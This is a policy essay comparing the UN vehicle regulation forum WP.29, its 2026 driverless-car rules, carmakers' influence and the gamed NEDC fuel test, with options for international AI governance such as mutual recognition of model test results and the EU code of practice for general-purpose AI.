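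The last candidate, another country's whole licensing regime, requires the most trust. A government would accept any model that the other country had licensed, including later updates. The EU has a similar arrangement for personal data, in which the Commission can decide that a foreign country's protection is adequate and let data flow there. The EU's highest court has struck down two such decisions concerning the United States, in 2015 and 2020.

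For models offered over the internet, a government could recognise a foreign licence and block unlicensed services. It would have little to decide about published weights, since a licence to publish them in one country makes the model available almost everywhere. There may also be no foreign licence to recognise. Faveri and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that no federal law or regulation in the United States applied to systems such as large language models.

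### Starting with test methods and results

Of these candidates, test results seem the best place to start, once governments agree on the methods. Two governments can't compare their findings if one measures a model's ability to help with a cyberattack by giving it a written quiz and the other by letting it attack a practice network. With a common method, each could check the reliability of the other's laboratories by repeating a sample of their tests before depending on them. Recognising results would also avoid duplicating tests that need rare expertise, and each government would still decide whether a model is safe enough.

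Mutual recognition in the vehicle industry started with parts and took sixty years to reach whole vehicles. The roadmap that Faveri and colleagues propose for standards bodies follows a similar order, with faster work on standards before certification. Drawing on other industries, they also recommend setting definitions and measurement standards early.

The objection is that recognition without trust invites makers to look for the easiest authority, even if states recognise only test results. A photometer gives much the same reading of a headlamp in any competent laboratory, but a finding that a model can't do something dangerous depends on how hard the testers tried to make it do so, including their time, tools and skill. Two laboratories could follow the same written method and reach different results, and a developer would have reason to prefer the one that tried less.

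It is uncertain how often vehicle manufacturers seek out lenient authorities abroad. Tesla, an American company, was free to choose its European authority, yet the one it chose took a year and a half. The Volkswagen and Fiat cases suggest a different danger, that national authorities will be lenient with manufacturers from their own country. Volkswagen's home authority failed to catch it, and Fiat's defended it. AI has few leading developers, and their home governments want them to succeed, so leniency at home may matter more than developers seeking it abroad.

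Governments could reduce both risks by choosing the tester, requiring it to report how much effort it put into testing, and keeping the right to repeat any test. The 1958 Agreement rules out retesting as a condition of sale, so an AI agreement would have to offer weaker recognition than the vehicle treaty at first. Recognition would save no work if every government repeated every test, but occasional checks might be enough to expose a careless laboratory. If a model's weights are private, the developer would have to give a foreign government access for those checks. An American or Chinese company might refuse, or its own government might forbid the access.

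## How fast does the forum make rules, and how does that compare with AI?

WP.29's recent rules on vehicle software and automated driving took about two to twelve years to reach a vote, depending on the rule and on which meeting counts as the start. They took effect six or seven months after the vote.

| Rule | Work began | Vote | In force | Start to vote | Vote to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
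| Nos. 155 and 156 (cybersecurity, software updates) | December 2016 | June 2020 | January 2021 | 3 years 6 months | 7 months |
| No. 157 (automated lane keeping) | February 2015, or September 2018 as a separate rule | June 2020 | January 2021 | 5 years 4 months, or 1 year 9 months | 7 months |
| No. 171 (driver assistance) | about 2021 | March 2024 | September 2024 | about 3 years | 6 months |
| GTR No. 20 (electric vehicle safety) | March 2012 | March 2018 | country by country | 6 years | none fixed |
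| No. 185 (automated driving systems) | November 2014, or November 2023 for the drafting | June 2026 | 30 January 2027, if few parties object | 11 years 7 months, or 2 years 7 months | 7 months |
| GTR No. 26 (its twin) | as No. 185 | June 2026 | country by country | as No. 185 | none fixed |

The last column hardly varies because the UN takes a few weeks to send out the text and the 1958 Agreement then gives parties six months to object. Amendments follow the same route. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R175* (2026), an amendment that the committee passed in late June 2025 took effect on 11 January 2026.

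The start dates involve more judgement. The task force on cybersecurity and software updates first met on 21 December 2016, and its participants included China, Japan, the United States and the European Commission (Shields, *ITS Security Standardization Overview*, 2017). Its schedule included a trial of the draft rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity/Software Updates task force update* (2019) quotes the British co-chair as saying the draft "worked and provided value". The group then revised the draft and collected what it had learned in an interpretation document.

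Work on lane keeping began as part of a wider project. In February 2015 a working party set up a group on automated steering above 10 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to establish an informal working group on Automatically Commanded Steering Function* (2015). Two years later WP.29 asked for work on Level 3, at which the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request, and Level 4, at which nobody needs to be ready to take over in the places where the system works. The group did not propose a separate regulation on lane keeping until September 2018, and that regulation then took less than two years.

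UNECE officials dated the adoption of UN Regulation No. 171 to February 2024. That was presumably when GRVA approved it, since WP.29 met in the first week of March.

### Automated driving, 2014 to 2026

WP.29 took up automated driving in November 2014, when it endorsed new terms of reference for an informal group on intelligent transport systems, chaired by Japan and Britain. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to revise the Terms of Reference for the Intelligent Transport Systems* describes a plan to concentrate on automated driving and work towards global requirements where regulation proved necessary. The group's first task was to define the levels of automation. WP.29's chair called for "flexible and swift actions". In 2015 UNECE's executive secretary urged governments and carmakers to bring their regulatory work to the forum, and the G7's transport ministers supported the idea.

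GRVA replaced the working party on brakes in 2018. In June 2019 Japan presented a framework document on behalf of China, the EU, the United States and itself. It listed the safety principles that automated vehicles should meet and included a table of current and planned work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019). At the same session WP.29 approved mandates for groups on functional requirements, validation methods and data recording. The first two groups produced guidelines that formed the basis for the 2026 rules.

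WP.29 decided in November 2023 to write binding rules for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory approach for Automated Driving Systems* (2023) reproduces the proposal, which called for a single drafting group to prepare both a UN Regulation and a GTR by 2026. WP.29 set June 2026 as the target date. Canada offered to host the group's leaders in Ottawa in March 2024. In June 2024, Richard Damm, GRVA's chair, told reporters that a two-year schedule was "very ambitious".

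The group submitted its drafts in time for GRVA's meeting of 19–23 January 2026, where the working party approved them. Both treaty committees voted on them on 24 June. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) credits the result to "two years of intensive drafting" after a decade of groundwork. At the January meeting, the Canadian delegate recalled that the work had started a decade earlier, while OICA, the carmakers' international association, congratulated GRVA on finishing "in a short time".

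### January 2027, not July 2026

Reports of the June vote gave two dates for entry into force. UN News said the rules would take effect in roughly a month, which ERTICO took to mean late July in *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

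The January 2027 date is correct for the UN Regulation. The United Nations received the text on 28 July and notified the parties two days later, so the regulation takes effect on 30 January 2027, when the objection period ends, unless enough parties object. The one-month figure does not match either instrument. It may have been an estimate of how long UNECE would take to send the text to New York, which took just under five weeks.

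The GTR was established on the day of the vote, but it has no common date of application because each government must first put it through its own lawmaking. In January the American delegate said the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment. National lawmaking can be slow. NHTSA proposed an American standard based on GTR No. 9, an earlier regulation on protecting pedestrians, in September 2024, almost sixteen years after the parties established it in November 2008.

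A manufacturer may therefore be able to use a common approval in Europe and Japan in early 2027, while the United States could still be consulting on whether to adopt the same requirements. Any estimate of how long an international AI rule will take should include the domestic stage, which international negotiators do not control.

### What slowed the work

Part of the delay was deliberate. In a press conference transcribed in UNECE's *Regulating autonomous vehicles* (2024), deputy executive secretary Dmitry Mariyasin recalled a 2015 UN warning that moving quickly would be difficult because safety came first. Officials also had little experience to draw on, since hardly any driverless vehicles were on the road.

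Drafting itself took years. In March 2022, almost three years after receiving its mandate, the group on functional requirements brought its guidelines to WP.29. The American delegate said the document was not mature enough and advised against issuing it officially at the next session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). UNECE did not announce that GRVA's guidelines were complete until mid-2024.

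Experts were also in short supply. In 2019 GRVA told the new requirements group to organise its meetings so that the leaders of the steering group could finish their own work first, for instance by using the same dates and venues. The projects on lane keeping and full automation needed some of the same people, so the forum could not run both at full speed at once. AI testing also depends on a small number of specialists, and governments would have to take them off model evaluations to send them to drafting meetings.

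WP.29 also had to revise its existing rules, because many UN Regulations assumed that a vehicle had a driver, with a seat, a steering wheel and warning lights. In March 2022 it asked all its working parties to search their regulations for such assumptions within a year. The search led to 93 proposed amendments, some of which were still under review three months before the vote. Frontier AI has no comparable body of international technical rules to revise, which would save negotiators some time but leave them with fewer agreed definitions and test methods.

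### What sped it up

The target date worked because WP.29 held to it. In 2023 Britain, with the EU's support, had asked for a timetable against which the drafting group should report. In November 2025 the French delegate, speaking for the experts revising the old regulations, warned of possible delays and offered to split the amendments between the June and November 2026 sessions. WP.29 refused and kept to June. The European Commission's representative suggested that governments could, if necessary, submit texts directly to WP.29, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). In December 2025 the working party on passive safety approved 18 amendments in a four-day session. WP.29's committee eventually passed 92 amendments in all, one fewer than the number proposed in March.

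WP.29 also changed its working methods by letting GRVA hold its extra workshops online and in English only, which avoided the cost and scheduling of interpreters. Four automotive industry and engineering organizations provided the drafting group's secretaries.

The drafters would probably have missed the deadline without the earlier groundwork. When they started in 2024, the two earlier groups had already spent nearly five years on their guidelines, and governments had agreed on levels of automation and safety principles. Drafting took only two years, but that is a poor guide to how long a new subject takes from the beginning. An AI negotiation that started without agreed definitions would have to allow time for groundwork like that done from 2014 to 2023, or rely on work done elsewhere.

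Leaving out numerical limits also helped shorten the negotiations. To set a minimum following distance or a maximum failure rate, governments would have had to justify the figure with data and agree on it for many kinds of road and traffic. The common text instead sets a standard of performance at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". It is impossible to measure how much time this saved, because nobody drafted a numerical version.

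It also left some of the work until after the vote. Data recording was still unsettled when GRVA approved the drafts in January. The secretariat warned that relying on a late informal document carried administrative risks, and the Chinese delegate said that an annex also needed attention, according to GlobalAutoRegs' January *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). The drafters added the recording provisions by May, but a revised guidance document on them isn't due until June 2027. The drafting group has also asked for authority to prepare at least two rounds of amendments to the new rules, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the request. If the first round follows the 2026 calendar, with a vote in June and entry into force the next January, it will take effect in January 2029, two years after the original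 regulation.

### How many doublings is a WP.29 timetable?

AI developers have no equivalent of the automation levels, but they do have a widely used measure of how fast their models improve. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, applied a similar measure to cybersecurity tasks, with a stricter success rate of 80%, and estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

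A doubling time of four months lies between the two recent estimates and is a reasonable central figure. At that rate, the length of the tasks would double three times, growing by a factor of 8, in the year between GRVA's approval in January 2026 and entry into force in January 2027. Over two years of drafting, it would double six times, growing by a factor of 64.

| Doubling time | Over 1 year (approval to entry into force) | Over 2 years (drafting) |
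|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 doublings, 17 times | 8.2 doublings, about 290 times |
| 4 months | 3 doublings, 8 times | 6 doublings, 64 times |
| 196 days | 1.9 doublings, 3.6 times | 3.7 doublings, 13 times |

Even if governments agreed on a text immediately, the six-month objection period would last one and a half doublings at the central rate, nearly a threefold increase.

METR's figures for the period support the middle row. GPT-4, released eight months before WP.29 set its deadline in November 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In January 2026, the month of GRVA's approval, METR's table listed a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is about 90 times as long, or roughly six and a half doublings. METR later corrected its model of the data, which cut recent values by up to 20%, but that still leaves about six doublings.

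The table assumes that a trend fitted to past models will continue, and estimates of its speed differ by more than a factor of two. METR's tasks come largely from software work, so the horizon is a poor guide to other abilities, such as how persuasive a model is. It also measures the difficulty of tasks that a model completes about half the time, which isn't reliable enough for most jobs that people would leave unsupervised. Risk also doesn't rise in proportion to task length. If task length grew eightfold, the risk could hardly change, or it could jump because the model had become able to complete one particular kind of attack.

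Rules don't all become obsolete as fast as models improve. A duty to keep an audited safety organisation still applies when the models change, but a prescribed test can quickly become outdated. METR published the current version of its test suite in January 2026, and by May it was warning that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had run out of useful tasks for the newest models. If governments had written that suite into a treaty annex in January, the newest models would have outgrown it before a vote in June.

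### Too slow, or early?

UN officials have presented the forum as ahead of the technology. In June 2024 Guichard said that regulations for electric vehicles were ready when the vehicles came on the market, and that a framework for hydrogen vehicles was in place should industry want to mass-produce them. Rules for automated vehicles were also meant to be ready in time. No mass-produced Level 4 vehicles were on sale yet, and Mariyasin said that serious regulatory work was advancing even though the hype might be disappearing.

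Electric vehicles are a weaker precedent than Guichard suggested. UN Regulation No. 100, a basic rule on their electrical safety, dates from 1996, long before they were common, but it applied in only part of the world. The parties did not establish GTR No. 20, a global safety regulation that included the United States and China, until March 2018, more than seven years after Nissan's Leaf went on sale.

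The forum's rules for robotaxis also came after the first commercial services but before the mass market. The Straits Times cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, across more than two dozen major cities. These vehicles went into service without any global rules. The EU had also acted sooner than the forum, adopting approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends. Still, 8,000 vehicles is only around five in every million of the world's roughly 1.5 billion cars.

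The forum was early in this second sense mainly because autonomous vehicles arrived later than expected. Mariyasin recalled hopes that they would be on the streets for the 2020 Olympics. If they had been, the forum could have offered a framework document about a year old and a lane-keeping regulation that had not yet taken effect. The delay gave governments time to finish the guidelines and settle their disagreements, so the 2014 to 2026 timetable depended partly on luck.

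Even after a rule takes effect, the car market gives regulators time. Damm put the average age of cars in developed countries at eight to ten years, so a new technology takes many years to spread through the fleet. The IEA's forecast of between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis by 2035 implies that the number will double roughly every 14 to 19 months from the 2025 figure. An AI developer can release a new model to all its users in a day, without building new factories or waiting for owners to replace old products. UNECE's 2024 defence, that regulators had begun before the product reached the market, no longer applies to frontier models, because people already use them at work and at home.

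The stronger argument, then, is that anything like the forum's full procedure, from first group to binding text, would be too slow for AI. Its intermediate documents partly solve this problem. In March 2022, when the United States thought the guidelines too immature to publish officially, the European Commission's representative said the EU had already taken their concepts into account in its own legislation. The EU adopted its rules for fully automated vehicles that year, four years before the forum voted. Governments that want to act sooner can use a shared draft in the same way, though they may then return to the negotiations with national rules they are reluctant to change.

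## How much do manufacturers shape the rules?

Manufacturers have no vote at WP.29, but governments sometimes vote on wording that manufacturers wrote. In May 2026, for example, GRVA restored content to the driverless rules from a working paper by OICA, the carmakers' association. The paper dealt with the data that a manufacturer must keep from validating its simulations, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Government experts had accepted the content, but such details about tests and records can determine how much manufacturers must do to comply with a rule.

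### What the associations do

CLEPA represents European parts suppliers, and IMMA represents motorcycle manufacturers. Like OICA, both join government experts in the working parties and drafting groups, where they can submit documents and take part in the discussion.

Manufacturers sometimes write the first draft. In March 2018 the manufacturers' association OICA presented technical requirements for a device that stores data on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage System for Automated Driving* (2018) describes the text as "certification-neutral", which presumably means it would suit both type approval and self-certification. WP.29 ran out of time to review it that November. The 2026 rules require such a recorder, but OICA's draft did not settle its design. A subgroup prepared its own provisions, and in November 2025 OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA were asking for changes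 to them.

Industry also drafts formal amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, CLEPA and OICA submitted a change to UN Regulation No. 79, the steering rule, in January 2026 that would let authorities approve automated vehicles without manual controls. Governments could reject or rewrite the proposal, but they started from the regulated companies' wording.

The associations also lobby over timing. In June 2022 CLEPA and OICA urged WP.29 to finish its framework for automated vehicles by 2025. CLEPA's *WP.29 meeting discussed global safety assessment method and certification for autonomous vehicles* argues that companies needed legal certainty to plan products and that regions might otherwise write separate rules. CLEPA also said it was still pressing the case with government delegations. The forum later chose June 2026, so the industry got its framework about a year later than it had asked.

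Manufacturers can also influence the agenda by declining to lead work on a subject. In March 2026 WP.29 discussed the rules for small four-wheeled vehicles that share a legal category with motorcycles. IMMA, the motorcycle manufacturers' association, replied that its members made no automated vehicles of this kind, that it saw no urgency and that it could not lead the work, though it wanted to be consulted (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). A government that wants rules for automated versions will have to find the experts itself.

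### Counting the papers

The forum's public documents allow a rough count of who proposed what. GlobalAutoRegs lists 278 documents on the driverless rules for 2025. About 100 name a submitter, and the rest are mostly agendas, status reports, working drafts and tables of comments.

| Submitter | Documents in 2025 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom, alone or with others | 26 |
| OICA, CLEPA or both | 19 |
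| China | 13 |
| SAE, the engineering society | 7 |
| ETSC, the road-safety group, with the Netherlands | 1 |

Of the papers with a named submitter, OICA and CLEPA submitted a little under a fifth, more than China but fewer than Britain. Judging by their titles, the industry papers are mostly about what compliance would involve: what to disclose about staff, how to protect confidential reports, and whether a safety case could replace the usual assessment of a vehicle's stability control.

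The count measures activity, and a correction to one definition counts as much as a draft of a whole chapter. It also leaves out spoken contributions and the work of the drafting group's secretaries, whom industry and engineering organisations supplied. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that manufacturers wrote the rules while governments watched.

Academic research on manufacturers' influence over international rules has mostly looked at bodies other than WP.29. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed firms about the private organisations that set international product standards. European firms tended to have more influence than American ones, which they attributed to national systems that informed European firms earlier and gave them a more unified voice. If the same is true at WP.29, counting final votes would miss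 most of the firms' influence, because they would exert it while a text is still being written.

### The laboratory fuel test

The New European Driving Cycle, or NEDC, is the best-documented case of an inaccurate vehicle test whose results favored manufacturers. European authorities used it until 2017 to measure new cars' fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions, and UN Regulation No. 101 also prescribed it. A technician drove the car on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes and 11 km, with gentle acceleration, long stops and an average speed of about 34 km/h. Officials had created the urban part around 1970 and added a faster part two decades later, mainly to compare exhaust pollution.

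Under the procedure, manufacturers could legally test a car without its optional equipment, start with a fully charged battery, use the warm end of the permitted temperature range, and declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the measured one. These allowances became much more valuable in 2009, when the EU limited the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars and set fines for exceeding the limit. Many governments also taxed cars on the declared figure.

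The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research group that commissioned the road tests that led to the Volkswagen case, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies. Its estimates vary by about a point between editions.

| Year in which the cars were new | Real emissions above the official figure |
|---|---|
| 2001 | about 9% |
| 2011 | about 25% |
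| 2015 | about 42% |
| 2017 | about 39% |

In 2015 a car officially rated at 5 litres per 100 km would on average have used about 7.1 litres on the road (5 × 1.42). The gap also made the EU's cuts in carbon dioxide emissions from new cars look larger than they were. The official average for new cars fell from about 170 g per kilometre in 2001 to about 120 g in 2015, a cut of 29%. Adding the gap to each figure gives about 185 g and 170 g, a cut of only 8%.

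Driving habits can't have changed enough in fourteen years to explain this growth, so most of it must have come from how manufacturers designed and prepared cars for the test. That doesn't prove they wrote the loopholes. Officials designed the test cycle before its result was worth much money, and governments kept it for years after the result became valuable.

WP.29 started work on a replacement test procedure, the WLTP, in the late 2000s and established it as GTR No. 15 in March 2014. Carmakers' experts worked on it alongside officials. The drafters built its driving cycle from about 765,000 km of recorded driving in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The cycle lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 km and reaches 131 km/h. The car stands still for 13% of the time, about half the share in the old cycle. The WLTP also counts the effect of optional equipment and tightens the rules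 for preparing the car.

Manufacturers lost something real, since the official emissions of the same cars rose by about a fifth. They also gained some things:

- Each car now changes gear at points calculated from its own power and weight, whereas the old test fixed them for every car. This is more realistic, and it also spares powerful cars from driving in unsuitably low gears.
- The EU began using the new test in September 2017 but went on judging manufacturers' compliance with their emissions targets on figures converted back to the old one until the end of 2020.
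- Plug-in hybrids received very low official figures because the test assumed that owners would drive mostly on electricity.

The changeover also gave manufacturers a new way to weaken later targets. The EU planned to set these as percentage cuts from 2021 results under the new test, so a high starting figure would make them easier to meet. In July 2018 the European Commission reported that manufacturers were declaring figures on average 4.5% above their own measurements. Had that continued, a car with measured emissions of 100 g would have entered the baseline at 104.5 g. A 15% cut would then have required 88.8 g, a real reduction of 11.2%. The EU prevented this by basing the starting point on measured values.

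Governments could also adjust the common test. The GTR sets the laboratory at 23°C, and the EU requires a correction to 14°C, which is closer to Europe's average temperature. Japan left out the fastest phase because its traffic is slower.

The new test narrowed the gap, but two analyses using different methods found it still well above zero five years or less after the test was introduced. The ICCT's analysis of German drivers' records put the gap at about 8% in 2018 and 14% in 2022. The Commission, using fuel meters that the EU has required in new cars since 2021, found that petrol cars registered that year emitted about 24% more than their official figures and diesels about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures.

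### What the industry asked of the driverless rules

After the June vote, CTV News (2026) reported that carmakers had feared vehicles developed for one market could be shut out of others. This gave them a commercial reason to want the 2026 rules, so their public requests were more about the content of the rules than about whether to have them.

The American requests are the easiest to examine, because NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sought public comment on the draft GTR. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, replied with 22 pages of objections. AAMVA (2026), the association of the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, had asked three weeks earlier for the rules to go further.

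| Subject | Alliance for Automotive Innovation | AAMVA | January 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving standard | Use "unreasonable risk" until a human benchmark is measurable | Supports the performance framework | At least as good as a competent and careful human driver |
| Collisions | Drop the absolute ban | No request | The system must not cause a collision |
| Traffic law | Treat compliance as a design goal | Explicit duty to obey all local law | The system must comply with traffic rules |
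| Review of the safety case | Audits instead of approval before sale; in-house reviewers allowed | Pre-approval and independent third-party review | Independent review, with no statement on whether the reviewer must be an outsider |
| Disclosure | Strict confidentiality; redacted versions where appropriate | Public summaries and safety statistics | Documents go to authorities and assessors |

Some of the Alliance's objections are technically strong. Nobody has defined the careful human driver numerically, so a company can't prove that it has matched one. A vehicle can also do everything right and still hit something when a sensor is blocked or another driver swerves. The Alliance pointed out that a reporting threshold based on "medical attention" could cover somebody who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. Other objections protect companies' interests more directly. The Alliance warned that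 safety documents could become evidence in American lawsuits and wanted protection against their use as admissions.

Together, the requests would leave a regulator little to do before a vehicle goes on sale. The Alliance opposed the human benchmark as too vague, many process requirements as too detailed, and advance review as beyond NHTSA's legal powers. It accepted monitoring after launch, and safety cases as documents that officials could inspect.

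The Alliance did not get its main changes in Geneva. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the adopted rules still require automated systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The draft ban on causing a collision, which Sidley quoted in March, is not among the subjects GlobalAutoRegs lists for the final round of changes to the twin UN Regulation. ERTICO reports that the adopted text also uses the test of unreasonable risk, which the Alliance preferred, but the January draft already contained that test. AAMVA had no more visible success than the Alliance.

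This is weak evidence that industry lacked influence, because both letters arrived after GRVA had approved the draft in January. OICA and CLEPA had already taken part in the work for two years. In December 2025, for example, OICA asked for clarification of what manufacturers must disclose about their personnel. OICA evidently did not get that requirement removed, because in February the Alliance still objected that the simulation rules covered the qualifications of individual employees. OICA's proposal on data retention did reach the final text. In March its representative said the industry was satisfied, especially that the rules bridged the two treaties and their different certification systems.

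Companies can support an international text and still contest most of its provisions at home. The Alliance objected to the GTR but urged the United States to vote for it. A yes vote committed the government only to begin domestic rulemaking, and the Alliance said it would oppose any implementation that conflicted with existing American standards. American law also requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, which gives carmakers a better argument in Washington than they had in Geneva.

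### Safety groups, motorists and animals

Groups other than governments and manufacturers can also submit proposals to the forum. ETSC, the road-safety group that later campaigned over Tesla, proposed an amendment to the driver-assistance rules in September 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*. In April 2025 it proposed a change to the draft driverless rules together with the Netherlands. The FIA, the federation of motoring clubs, also attends WP.29 meetings, but the 2025 list includes no paper on the driverless rules submitted under its name. It may have contributed in discussion or through the unsigned comment tables.

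Sentient Futures' proposal to count animals as road users is a useful test of outsiders' access to the rulemaking process, because no carmaker or government had an obvious reason to sponsor it. It came only a month before the vote, but GRVA deferred it rather than dismissing it. Three later proposals take up the idea, though no author is listed in their published summaries. They would change the guidance document but not the regulation.

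The first, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, interprets "other road user" to include sentient beings that may be in a vehicle's path but can't be expected to follow traffic rules, such as children and animals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another adds animals to the examples of what a system may meet on the road, and the last adds animals and children to the list of safety-relevant objects, including any underneath the vehicle. Grouping animals with children avoids the question of whether animals have a claim of their own, since a system that expects every small road user to behave like an adult pedestrian is also dangerous to children.

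A small group could get a hearing even late in the process, but changing binding text is harder because it takes years of attending meetings. In 2025 alone, the drafting group met in Petten, Tokyo, Helsinki and Vancouver. Outsiders could join online, but a carmakers' association can assign staff to the subject full time, while a charity usually has to focus on a few clauses.

### Do governments really decide?

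Defenders of the system make three points, each partly true: manufacturers know the technology best, the forum publishes its documents, and governments make the decisions.

Officials depend on industry's knowledge. The Alliance claimed that no government could yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisaged. But manufacturers aren't the only source of expertise. The University of Warwick's *Global rules for automated vehicles announced* describes eight years of work on the driverless rules with governments, companies, academics and advocacy organisations. The university's engineering department also submitted papers on how to assess training data. In the fuel case, outsiders found the gap by collecting ordinary drivers' fuel records, which no carmaker controlled. Officials could have commissioned the same comparison much earlier.

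The forum publishes its documents, which is a strength. Anyone can see that OICA submitted the paper on data retention in December 2025 and that GRVA restored it in May. But the documents don't show which arguments persuaded delegates in meetings, or what companies told their own ministries beforehand. Publication also mainly helps people who have time to read several hundred documents a year.

Governments do make the decisions at WP.29, and the Council of the EU fixes the EU's position before each session. The more serious problem is that governments with large car industries often want what those industries want. In October 2015, weeks after the Volkswagen scandal broke, EU governments set the limits for the new road test of diesel emissions. Manufacturers had no vote on that decision either, but the limits were more lenient than the Commission had proposed. From 2017, new models could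 emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80.

The evidence suggests that manufacturers' influence is limited in scope. They have seldom needed to stop a rule, and they sometimes ask for one sooner than governments can deliver it. They have the most influence over how an authority measures compliance, where the details are technical, few outsiders follow them, and a small tolerance can be worth a great deal of money.

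### A few developers and a code of practice

AI developers would have more of this influence than carmakers. Testing a model involves many choices like those in the old fuel test, such as which version to test, which tools to give it and how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability. The developer usually knows the most about these choices. Outside researchers can test a public model, but they have no equivalent of drivers' fuel records to show how it behaves in everyday use, because records of users' conversations stay on the developer's servers.

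Another risk, besides weak rules, is that technical standards become trade barriers. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that this can happen when established firms capture the standards or smaller firms can't afford to comply. The Alliance similarly complained that the costs of the driverless rules would fall hardest on small manufacturers and newcomers. A large AI developer might therefore support a demanding audit if its rivals would struggle to pay for it.

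The nearest AI counterpart to the forum's drafting groups is the process that produced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This voluntary code sets out how companies can show they meet the AI Act's duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety. The European Commission's AI Office organised the work, but 13 independent experts, most of them academics or researchers, led four working groups and wrote the text. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations registered to take part, including developers, trade associations, copyright holders, academics and campaigners.

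The process was much faster than WP.29's. It opened in September 2024, produced drafts in November, December and March, and ended with the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft. Model developers also attended separate workshops with the experts who led the groups. The campaign organisations Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticised this as privileged access. The Commission could reply that the developers would have to apply the code.

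The most disputed change was to the list of risks that every developer of a very powerful model must assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over AI. The March draft moved discrimination to a second list of risks for developers to consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested, and Reporters Without Borders left the process. The final version still requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which of these are serious.

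This change may be the result of lobbying, or it may follow from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk as risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. Much simpler software can discriminate on a large scale, so discrimination may not fit that definition. Although many developers disliked it, the code kept a requirement that independent outsiders evaluate the riskiest models before release. It allows exceptions, for example when a similar model has already proved safe or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

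Having independent authors should have made the code less open to industry influence than a WP.29 text, whose drafting group had secretaries from industry, but it is hard to tell whether it did. The AI Office published the drafts and summaries of the feedback, but not each participant's comments on each clause, so an outsider can't trace a change to a company the way they can trace the data-retention paper to OICA.

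Developers also had leverage that carmakers lack. A carmaker that rejects a UN Regulation can't get the approval it needs under that regulation, whereas an AI developer could decline to sign the code and keep selling its models, so long as it showed compliance with the Act in some other way. Meta declined, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed all of it. The code would have had little effect if none of these companies had accepted it, so its drafters had a reason to accommodate the largest developers even where their arguments were poor.

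## How did the United States, China and Europe come to back one text?

On 24 June 2026 the treaty committees in Geneva adopted the driverless rules as two texts with nearly the same technical requirements: UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement and GTR No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement. The United States, China and Canada voted only on the GTR, while the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom voted on both. The governments wanted common requirements, but they check vehicles in incompatible ways, and none was willing to rebuild its system for driverless cars.

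### One set of requirements in two legal forms

Besides technical requirements, a UN Regulation contains clauses for approval authorities on applications, approval marks, extensions and faulty production. A GTR leaves out these clauses, which NHTSA would have no use for, and includes a statement of the technical reasons for the rule. A government can draw on that statement when it has to justify the same rule at home.

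Connected Automated Driving's *Worldwide level* traces the two agreements to the split between type approval and self-certification. China does not fit that split neatly, because its ministries approve vehicles before sale, as European authorities do, but it has stayed outside the 1958 Agreement. The GTR therefore had to suit governments that check vehicles before sale and those that check them afterwards.

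Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell the same driverless van in Germany, the United States and China, and has written one safety case for it, a structured argument, with evidence, that the van is acceptably safe. In Germany the approval authority would examine the safety case, audit the company's safety procedures and grant an approval under Regulation No. 185. Japan would have to accept that approval if it applies the regulation. In the United States the company could sell the van without showing the safety case to any federal official, as long as the van met the ordinary safety standards, though some states might require a permit. In China the company would have to satisfy a national standard. Much of the evidence could be the same in all three countries, but only the German approval would be recognized in other countries.

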